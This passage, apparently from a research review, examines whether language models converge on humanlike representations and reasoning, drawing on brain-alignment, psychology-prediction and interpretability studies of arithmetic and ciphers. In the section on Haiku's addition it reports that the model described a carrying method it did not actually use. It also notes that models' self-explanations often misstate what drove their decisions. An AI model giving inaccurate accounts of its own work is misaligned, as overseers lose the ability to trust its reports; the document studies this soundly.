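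The researchers compared one vision network, DINOv2, with the language model OpenLLaMA. When they compared each item's ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) in the two networks, the overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of networks that took the same kind of input still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection alone can't explain the drop. When the researchers set k to 1% of the items, the overlap between pictures and text remained stable as the collection grew. The ten neighbours that Gröger and colleagues used were also about 1% of their items.

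Koepke and colleagues then tested whether the original trend had continued in 55 language models. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, newer models did not match DINOv2 as well as the old trend predicted. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. Using the same vision network throughout may have limited the match, but larger versions of DINOv2 gave the same result.

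Their last tests used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. On CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest distinctions, language and vision networks reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision networks. On representational similarity analysis, which compares the order of all pairwise distances, they reached only 51% to 58%.

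Within single categories, where the distinctions are finest, agreement was 77% to 85% of the level between vision networks, much better than for the full set of distances. The networks therefore seem to share some detail, which fits poorly with the conclusion that they share only coarse structure.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that networks share global structure as well as local neighbourhoods. The study connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two networks had in common. This overlap also tended to rise with model size after Gröger's correction. But the tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure is not very independent of the old one, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.97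 across the 204 pairs. The study also used 1,024 items, so it does not answer Koepke's objection.

They then gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two networks:

w = exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two lengths after rescaling, and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its credit at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and almost none at τ = 0.01. The real scores kept about 85%, 37% and 6%, roughly what we would expect if lengths typically differed by 10% to 20%. That difference is small, so the low scores at strict settings are weak evidence by themselves. The more important result is that larger models were no longer clearly more alike at smaller tolerances, because the increase in likeness with model size was the main evidence for convergence.

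The evidence therefore supports a weaker form of the hypothesis. Separately trained networks group roughly the same things together, even across pictures and text, but there is little evidence that they are converging on one complete representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers don't agree on what the common endpoint would be, and that alignment depends on the choice of test items as well as the choice of model. This resembles the earlier comparison with people, in which models reproduced human categories much better than typicality within them.

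The nearest-neighbour measures used here are closely related to a question psychologists ask people: "is X closer to Y or to Z?" According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), two systems agree on every such question exactly when each item's k nearest neighbours are the same in both systems for every k, provided there are no ties. A match at one value of k is therefore only part of what full agreement with people would require.

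Even full agreement would not settle what the representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If an internal state occurs whenever an animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night, it is unclear whether the state represents only horses or both horses and dimly lit cows. Finding the same state, with all the same correlations, in two networks would not answer this question.

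### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a more specific reason to expect convergence. A balloon contains a huge number of gas molecules, but someone across the room who wants to know whether it will burst needs only a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, because almost nothing else about the molecules matters at that distance. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most of the physical world is like this, that a wide variety of learners will find approximately the same summaries because those summaries carry the information that matters at a distance, and that human concepts are mostly such summaries.

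Wentworth and David Lorell give part of this a mathematical form in *Natural Latents* (2025). Let X and Y be two parts of the world. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, learning X tells us nothing more about Y.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from X alone, and also from Y alone.

For example, X and Y could be two sets of a thousand flips of the same biased coin. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second set from the first, so the bias mediates between them. Either set alone is enough to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points, so the bias is approximately redundant.

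The central result is that natural latents translate between learners. Suppose another learner makes the same predictions but explains the link between X and Y with its own mediating variable, M, so that X and Y are independent once M is fixed. X and Y each determine Λ, so if Λ could still vary with M fixed, X would give information about Y and the two would not be independent. Fixing M must therefore fix Λ, which means that the second learner's variable already contains the information in Λ. The result holds approximately when the conditions do.

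The proof assumes that the learners already agree in their predictions and that a natural latent exists for the parts of the world in question. It doesn't show that real networks use natural latents, and the paper offers only an intuitive argument that trained systems will tend to use them. A system with limited capacity should favour them because they are the smallest variables that mediate between those parts, and so should a system that can't rely on any single input, because several inputs reveal them.

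The comparisons between language and vision networks come closest to a large test, but they don't check either condition. The hypothesis predicts agreement on broad categories and disagreement on detail, but so do the other explanations.

Personality traits are a harder case than gases or coins. For kindness to be a natural latent linking how people behave at work and at home, it would have to be possible to infer someone's kindness from their behaviour in either setting alone. A single act is far from enough, because broad traits correlate only weakly with any specific behaviour. A long record of someone's conduct might be enough. If so, any careful observer of people would find "kind" a useful concept, whether or not the observer had read human text.

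### Vision networks and human choices

If larger networks converged on a representation that people share, they should make more humanlike choices. In 2023 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by comparing many vision networks with human similarity judgements, including odd-one-out choices for THINGS objects. The training data and objective affected the match with people much more than size and architecture, which made essentially no difference.

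This counts against the idea that capacity alone leads to humanlike representations. It doesn't show whether the similarity comes from shared text or a shared world, because better training data could help by covering more of the world or by including more human descriptions of it.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also greatly improved the match by fitting a linear transformation of the networks' activations to human choices. The transformation stretches some directions in the activations and shrinks others. The improvement carried over to other sets of human judgements, so the networks seem to contain much of the information people use but give it different weight, as language models did with colour.

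When every network is fitted to the data in this way, the one that fits best may not be the one most like the system that made the choices. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices. They then had each fitted network generate artificial choices and refitted all 20 networks to those choices. The network that had generated the choices did not always fit them best.

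### How well do language models predict brain activity?

Studies of the brain also rely on fitted transformations. Researchers record brain activity while people read or listen, give the same words to a language model, and fit a linear regression from the model's activations to the recordings. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity, measured on data left out of the fitting, is often called a brain score.

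Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, used recordings from electrodes on the brains of epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They tested how well models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters predicted the brain activity. Predictions improved with model size up to about 7 billion parameters, then levelled off. Trained models also did better than speech features, static word vectors and an untrained version of the smallest model in their main comparison.

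Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, asked whether a model's layers follow the same order as processing in the brain. For each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, they found the time, relative to the start of a word, when that layer best predicted brain activity. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes a classic language area, deeper layers best predicted later activity (r = 0.85). They found no such order in an area closer to the early stages of hearing.

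The 0.85 describes the order of the layers, not the accuracy of the predictions. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the 48 points are far from independent. Still, the pattern also appeared with Llama 2. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found that this agreement in timing increased with model size and the amount of preceding text.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models matched brain activity in Chinese, English and French, and that the middle layers matched it best. Next-word prediction, however, kept improving through to the final layer, so it doesn't explain why the middle layers were the best match. This is a reason to doubt that brains and models are alike because both predict the next word.

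### Position, sentence length and other simple features

A regression can predict brain recordings well for reasons unrelated to meaning. Brain activity changes slowly, so two sentences that a person reads one after the other produce similar recordings whatever they mean. If researchers assign sentences to training and test sets at random, a model can score well just by treating neighbouring sentences as similar.

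Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues showed how much this matters in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026), using three datasets from an influential 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues. They built a baseline that used no information about the words, only which samples were close in time. With random splits, it predicted brain activity at least as well as GPT-2 XL. When they held out whole passages or stories, the baseline scored zero, while GPT-2 XL still scored above zero.

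They then asked how much of GPT-2 XL's remaining success simple features could explain. The share is

1 − [R²(simple + model) − R²(simple)] / R²(model)

where R² is the proportion of variance predicted. If the model alone predicts 10%, the simple features 9% and both together 10.5%, the model adds 1.5 points to the simple features. The simple features therefore account for 85% of what it predicts.

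| Recordings | Simple features | Share of GPT-2 XL's prediction explained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people reading short passages | Sentence position and length, static word vectors | Over 85% |
| 5 people reading single sentences | Word position | Over 80% |
| 5 people listening to stories | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% |

Position and word rate also explained over 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict. Schrimpf and colleagues had taken the success of untrained models as a sign that the architecture itself makes a model more brainlike. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group as Hadidi, explains how a random network can carry information about position and word rate. The network gives sentences at the same position similar activations, and summing its activations over all the words gives a larger total for longer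 sentences.

Schrimpf's best-known finding was that models that predict text better also predict brain activity better. Under the stricter splits, this no longer held reliably among models that take context into account. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusion to these three datasets, and note that studies with longer recordings of natural stories often do find the link. Position can also correlate with meaning, since readers build up an interpretation as a sentence unfolds. A feature that records position may therefore predict brain activity that actually reflects content.

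*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports a broader negative result. To pass, a model had to beat strong controls, such as its own features shifted in time, and reproduce how activity in different parts of the brain is related. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. The test can give a positive result, since it detected similarity between repeated recordings in one dataset.

However, Jia's analysis failed to detect likeness between different people's brains in recordings from a podcast, so a model's failure on those recordings means little. Only 35 of 414 comparisons had even a positive correlation before Jia applied the controls. This suggests the analysis was much worse than Hong's at detecting prediction, so it is weak evidence that the likeness other studies found is spurious.

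Vision research has a similar problem. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that the relationships between visual areas are very stable from person to person, but that even the vision networks with the highest brain scores often fail to reproduce them.

### What the brain results say about the three explanations

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared ordinary language models with three networks of the same type (transformers) trained on other data. Only the models trained on human language correlated with brain activity. This counts against shared pressure as a full explanation, because if it were, similar networks with similar training should also have matched the brain. Information about position contributed a lot to the scores, in line with Hadidi's results, but position alone would not explain why human language mattered.

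Human language describes the world, so this comparison can't separate the effect of shared text from the effect of a shared world. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* comes a little closer. Language models' representations of picture captions predicted activity in the higher visual areas of people who saw only the pictures. Du and colleagues' dimensions from GPT-3.5 had similarly matched brain scans. Such a match can't come simply from the person and the model processing the same words. But other people wrote the captions after looking at the pictures, so the captions already reflected what people tend to notice.

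A better experiment would train one network on human descriptions of a set of scenes and another on recordings of the same scenes from sensors that nobody aimed, then compare both networks' representations with those of people who had seen the scenes. If the second network matched people as well as the first did, human text would not be needed to explain the similarity.

*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examined where language models poorly predicted brain responses to stories, and found two main themes, social and emotional understanding and common sense about physical things. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on texts about these themes improved its match with the brain. At least part of the gap therefore came from what that model had learned from text, rather than from its lack of a body or a social life.

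## Do models reach humanlike answers by humanlike steps?

Language models sometimes reach an answer through the same steps as a person, but they mostly don't when adding numbers, which is the best-studied case. Addition is a good test because we know the schoolbook method, carrying, exactly and the training text contains many explanations of it. Researchers have found a model that instead combines a rough estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit, which suggests that learning from human text isn't enough to teach a model human procedures. But people don't always carry when they add in their heads either, and they often misreport how they did it.

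### Two pathways for 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a network that is easier to interpret, with 30 million units again called features, to imitate part of the model's processing. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, they mapped which features contributed to the answer and how those features affected one another. Because this map describes the imitation, they checked it by suppressing or swapping features in Haiku itself.

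The map for 36 + 59 shows two pathways that run side by side.

| | Estimate | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read from the numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer. This method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, and it doesn't require the model to carry a 1. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. Only the last digit changed, as we would expect if separate pathways produce the two digits.

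Like many people, Haiku does part of its addition from memory. It has memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and it uses that fact in very different settings. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count from 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998.

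### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They gave three models every sum of two numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. The researchers found that the activation for a number a is approximately

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

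where C is a table of fitted weights. The first entry grows steadily with a. Each pair of cosine and sine goes round a circle once every T numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase, and here four circles share one line.

To add two numbers on a circle, one adds their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
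|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| T = 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

A perfect reading of the circle for T = 100 would identify the number, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a slightly noisy reading gives only an estimate. On the circle for T = 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart and much easier to distinguish. The helix could therefore support the same split as in Haiku, between estimating the answer and finding its last digit.

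To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then inserted the activation for the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Inserting a nine-term helix fitted to the activation raised it by 7.21, while nine principal components raised it by 6.13 and a polynomial by 3.09. GPT-J's layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

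However, the researchers could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they only infer rotation from the inputs and outputs. The helix for the sum also explained less of what happens in Llama, the most accurate of the three models.

### One method or many rules of thumb?

Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" spread over many neurons rather than a definite algorithm. For example, one neuron might respond when the first number is in the thirties, and another when the sum ends in 5. Each neuron makes some answers more probable, and the right answer gets the most combined support.

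The two accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to position on the T = 10 circle could look like a heuristic about last digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one method among several. The accounts differ on whether these mechanisms form a general procedure or only cover the cases that training happened to reward. GPT-J gets a fifth of these simple sums wrong, which fits a collection of narrow heuristics somewhat better, though a sound procedure with noisy inputs could also fail that often.

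Neither account describes the model carrying from right to left, plausibly because the textbook method doesn't suit the order in which a model produces its answer. A person adding on paper starts with the ones, so the carry is ready for the next column. A model that answers immediately writes the leading digits first, before any of the digits that determine the carry, or writes the whole sum as a single token.

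### What happens to the carry

With longer numbers, the model needs some way to allow for the columns to the right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They defined a carry potential

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is the whole-number part, 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

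A schoolchild works only with the whole number to be carried, but Qwen's final activations changed smoothly with Φ. Its mistakes were mostly off by one and clustered where Φ was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues attribute these mistakes to noise in the model's estimate of Φ. If Φ is 1.98 and the estimate is 0.03 too high, the model carries 2 instead of 1. A child who forgets to carry presumably does so about as often when Φ is 1.5 as when it is 1.98, so these errors suggest that the model uses a different process.

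The researchers could often correct the model's mistakes using the column total and carry potential they decoded from its activations, so the right information was often present even when the answer was wrong. This doesn't prove that the model computes with Φ in that form.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports steps closer to those a person would take. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, probes could read carries, sums and individual digits in an orderly sequence across the layers. But a probe can read a quantity that the model doesn't use, so the sequence alone doesn't show that the model uses each result to compute the next.

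A network can learn to represent carries when its training requires them. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit carry in a small model trained on multiplication problems in a suitable format. The paper suggests that large models lack one because their training data never required systematic carrying. If so, training on many descriptions of a procedure is not enough to make a network follow it internally.

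### Describing a method it did not use

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their map of the same conversation showed the estimate and last-digit pathways instead. Haiku's explanation has the first of the four kinds of likeness, because many people would give it, but not the last, because the steps Haiku used were different.

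Lindsey and colleagues explain that models learn to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusts the weights until the sums come out right, whatever the method. Models learn to explain addition by imitating human explanations, which describe carrying. A model's false account of its own method therefore needn't involve any intention to deceive.

The problem also occurs outside arithmetic. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several studies in which models' explanations systematically failed to describe what determined their decisions. The paper proposes training models to describe their internal processing, on the hypothesis that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model could.

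Working that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. If a model doing addition first writes out each column and carry, the later digits can depend on what it wrote, and it may be using the schoolbook method. It can still get each small sum within that method by combining an estimate with a last digit.

### People's own methods

The schoolbook method may be the wrong standard for humanlike mental arithmetic. Someone adding 36 and 59 in their head might add 60 to 36 and take away 1, or add 30 and 50, then 6 and 9. Children in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems* described both breaking numbers up from the left and working from right to left as in school. Participants in *Give or Take* reported recalling the answer to 63% of additions, counting for 24% and transforming the problem for 10%.

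Those figures are self-reports, and people may be wrong about how they do even the simplest sums. Most researchers think that adults recall the answer to 2 + 3. In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) argue that adults may instead count so fast that they don't notice. When people add 1 to a number from 2 to 4, they take about 28 milliseconds longer with each step up, as counting would predict. For somewhat larger problems, the rise is only 7 milliseconds. Jamie Campbell and Yalin Chen argue that adults do recall the answers and that competing memories cause the delays. If Thevenot and Barrouillet are right, an adult who says "I just know it" is describing the method incorrectly, much as Haiku did.

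Children can also start using a method before they can report it. In an experiment with problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, almost 90% of second graders used the shortcut of ignoring the fives before they could report it. Most reported it within five more problems.

Human arithmetic also has separable parts. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes patients with brain damage who lost arithmetic facts but kept procedures, and others with the reverse pattern. *Neural Correlates of Numerical Estimation* describes exact calculation as learned and verbal, and estimation as resting on an inborn sense of magnitude. These two abilities sound much like Haiku's two pathways, though they may be less separate in people than this description suggests. *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy* reviews cases of brain injury. Among patients with damage to that region, the four who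 could still estimate could also still calculate, and the four who had trouble estimating also had trouble calculating.

People also estimate, memorise facts and sometimes give a wrong account of their own method. But none of this research shows people getting an exact sum by combining a rough total with a last digit, so that step still looks different from what people do.

### Errors on simple ciphers

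A model's mistakes can show how it reaches its answers, even when researchers can't look inside it. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that models trained to predict text would make more mistakes when the right answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

One such task was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The steps for decoding are the same whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one. When a model's answer was badly wrong, it was often a familiar saying.

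Uncertain decoding combined with strong expectations would produce this pattern. Suppose the letters favour "slay" over "stay" by 4 to 1, but "stay" is 20 times as common in such sentences. The combined odds are then 5 to 1 for "stay". A careful reader has almost no doubt about each letter, so expectations hardly matter, but a hurried reader might well make the same mistake.

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy asked models to write out their reasoning while decoding shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They found a mixture of processes. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, which suggests that the models were working through steps and sometimes making mistakes. But it jumped at a shift of 13, the most common one online, which suggests memorisation. Models were also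 still more accurate when the correct answer was more probable text.

OpenAI trained o1 specifically to reason, and it did much better than earlier models but still did worse when the answer was improbable. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that the preview version decoded 47% of the least probable messages and 92% of the most probable. It also used more reasoning tokens on improbable answers. But it was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, a rare task that earlier models had often failed. An advantage for common tasks reappeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having it sort words that all began with "i".

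Later reasoning models show traces of the same patterns. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly, but its reasoning repeatedly cast doubt on the result because the decoded text made no sense in English. The model then failed to encode a message. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested prompts that spell out a strategy for a task. These prompts helped most with uncommon shifts, perhaps because they included instructions for wrapping around the end of the alphabet.

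Counting gives a similar result. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) asked four models to count items in lists of cities, chemicals, emojis and three other kinds of item. The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst kinds was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 and 24 for Claude Sonnet 4. More reasoning effort did not close o3's gap. The gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were 14 and 6 points. The smallest could easily be due to chance, since six scores would differ somewhat even if the kind of item had no effect. The researchers conclude that models approximate algorithms instead of carrying them out. They did not test people on the same lists, and all of these models are now more than a year old.

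A model can give the wrong count even when its activations contain the right one. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested six models and, in three of them, recovered the exact count from the activations more often than the model gave it in its answer. Letting the models reason first helped two of them considerably but hurt one, which recounted in groups until it reached the length limit.

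Some errors look more like those of a distracted person. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) had models answer questions about sentences while doing a second task. When the correct answer was "yes", their accuracy dropped mostly for implausible sentences, so they seem to have relied more on what usually happens than on what the sentence stated.

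### Where the steps do match

Lindsey and colleagues also found cases in which Haiku's intermediate steps resemble a person's. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, but the swap shows that the intermediate step affected the answer.

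Haiku also planned rhymes. In one couplet it wrote, the first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Steering the model towards a different word changed the ending, but only when the researchers did it at the line break. Many human poets also choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

One prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked what other symptom to check. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the word never appeared, and Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits an alternative diagnosis involving the bile ducts. A doctor works in roughly the same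 way, forming a diagnosis and then looking for a symptom that would confirm it.

These cases show that humanlike steps occur, but not how common they are. The researchers found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

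## Do scale and post-training make models more or less humanlike?

Training on human writing can make a model more like people on one measure and less like them on another. Newer base models predict people's choices in psychology experiments better than older ones, though post-training makes them slightly worse at this. In most English reading datasets, however, once a model predicts text well enough, further improvement makes its expectations less like a reader's.

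### Twenty-six million responses

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested both kinds of model on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. Each transcript records one person's whole session in plain words, including the instructions and every response.

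A model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns a probability p to the response the participant gave. Its score is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, averaged over responses, so lower is better. Du and colleagues used the same penalty to fit odd-one-out choices. Human mistakes count like any other response. In one transcript, a participant deciding whether compound words exist rejects "seaplane", and a model scores well on that response only if it gave the mistake a reasonable probability.

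The researchers compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with versions post-trained to follow instructions, to reason or to process images. The base model was more humanlike in almost every direct comparison. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual scores. The gap averaged 0.14 for reasoning models, 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.07 for vision models. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, so these gaps are very small.

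Within the Qwen family, base models predicted people better with each generation. The gap between base and instruction-tuned versions widened from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Because the base models were improving, the wider gap doesn't by itself mean that the newest post-trained models predict people worse than older ones.

Overconfidence could explain part of the gap between post-trained and base models, but not all of it. Suppose 70% of people choose the safer of two lotteries. A model that gives that choice a probability of 70% scores 0.61 on average, and a model that gives it 95% scores a worse 0.93, although both favour the same lottery. If post-training only made models overconfident, both kinds of model would be right equally often about the most likely response. Post-trained models were right less often, so they must also favour different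 responses. Binz and colleagues did not measure how much of the gap overconfidence explains.

The prompt format may also explain some of the difference, because base models learn to continue transcripts, while post-trained models learn to answer a user. The researchers also tried the usual chat format, but it made the instruction-tuned models' predictions worse.

The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. For reasoning, the researchers suggest that base models learn people's rules of thumb and biases from text, and that training on correct answers then overwrites them. This is plausible, since rewarding a model for solving logic puzzles would make it less likely to give the popular wrong answer.

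Describing the participant to the model hardly improved its predictions. Before the transcript, the researchers added an interview giving the person's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available. The effect ranged from d = −0.02 to 0.02 and was no better in developmental experiments, where age is known to matter. One reason may be that the transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, which are probably more useful for predicting the next one than nationality is. Hsu and colleagues' models did use some of a student's answers to predict others, but those answers were the only information the models had.

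### A model tuned on human choices

Post-training on human behaviour can also make a model better at predicting people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101. This dataset, the forerunner of Psych-201, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The researchers trained only a small adapter, equal to 0.15% of the model's weights, and calculated the training loss only on the human responses.

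The researchers compared Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models, which psychologists design for particular tasks, such as choosing between gambles. The table gives negative log-likelihoods.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
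| Three options where similar tasks had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur's lead over Llama is more convincing than its lead over the cognitive models. Guessing among three options would score 1.10, so almost nothing that the cognitive model in the third row learned from its two-option task carried over. The researchers also fitted each cognitive model with a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could learn a participant's habits from the transcript. In the later study, Centaur improved predictions on Psych-201 tasks outside its training data by d = 0.28 on average, twice as much as reasoning training worsened them.

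Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving plausibly without help, because a model that sees the person's real choices is corrected after every wrong prediction. Musslick (2025) considers this distinction crucial for such models. Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur act alone in two learning tasks. In one, a choice between two options with unknown rewards, it earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. It also explored the less familiar option about as much as people did, which many language models fail to do.

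Centaur also fit brain data better than Llama did, but the size of the gain differed greatly between two datasets. In scans of 94 people doing a learning task, Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's at every layer tested. In scans of five people reading sentences, the correlation rose by 0.007 when the researchers pooled all layers, and no single layer showed a significant gain. Training on choices seems to have mainly improved predictions of brain activity while people were making choices.

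### What Centaur's critics found

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested whether Centaur needs to understand its tasks. For the four tasks on which Centaur had done best, Liu and Ding deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to always answer "J", or deleted everything except the participant's choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks in the first two conditions and on two tasks in the third. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues.

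The order to answer "J" is weak evidence for this. The transcript that followed showed a participant who also pressed other keys, so anyone predicting that participant's choices would have ignored the order. The third condition is more damaging. A person who tends to repeat the last choice is predictable without any knowledge of the task, so some of Centaur's lead over the cognitive models must come from habits like this. These are real human habits, though, and Centaur did significantly better with the full text on every task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the critique does not refute the wider research programme but does "shift the burden of proof".

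Other tests found abilities no person has. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues at the University of Bristol tested how many digits Centaur could recall. According to press coverage quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), it recalled up to 256, while people commonly manage about seven. This is unsurprising, because the network has access to every token of its input, and training a small adapter on people's choices was unlikely to remove that ability. But the result does show that a model that closely matches people on 160 experiments may not match them on another.

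A more basic objection is that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that such a model would fit almost any data with some regularity, even if no mind produced it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. Both are right that Centaur's scores don't show whether it reaches its answers the way people do.

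Centaur can still help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. Another language model suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the rule got wrong. In those cases, people had followed a better expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighs both considerations fitted the data as well as Centaur did, and a person can understand it.

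### Larger models and slower readers

People look longer at words they did not expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability a language model assigns to the word in its context. A word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. They fit a regression that predicts reading times from each word's length and frequency, then check how much adding surprisal improves the fit. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites studies in which surprisal predicted reading times in eleven languages and each extra bit added about the same amount of time.

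In early studies, models that predicted text better also fitted human reading times better, but later studies found the reverse. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared models within two families on two datasets and found that every improvement in predicting text came with a worse fit to reading times. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that the fit of most models peaked after about two billion training tokens, and current models train on thousands of times as many.

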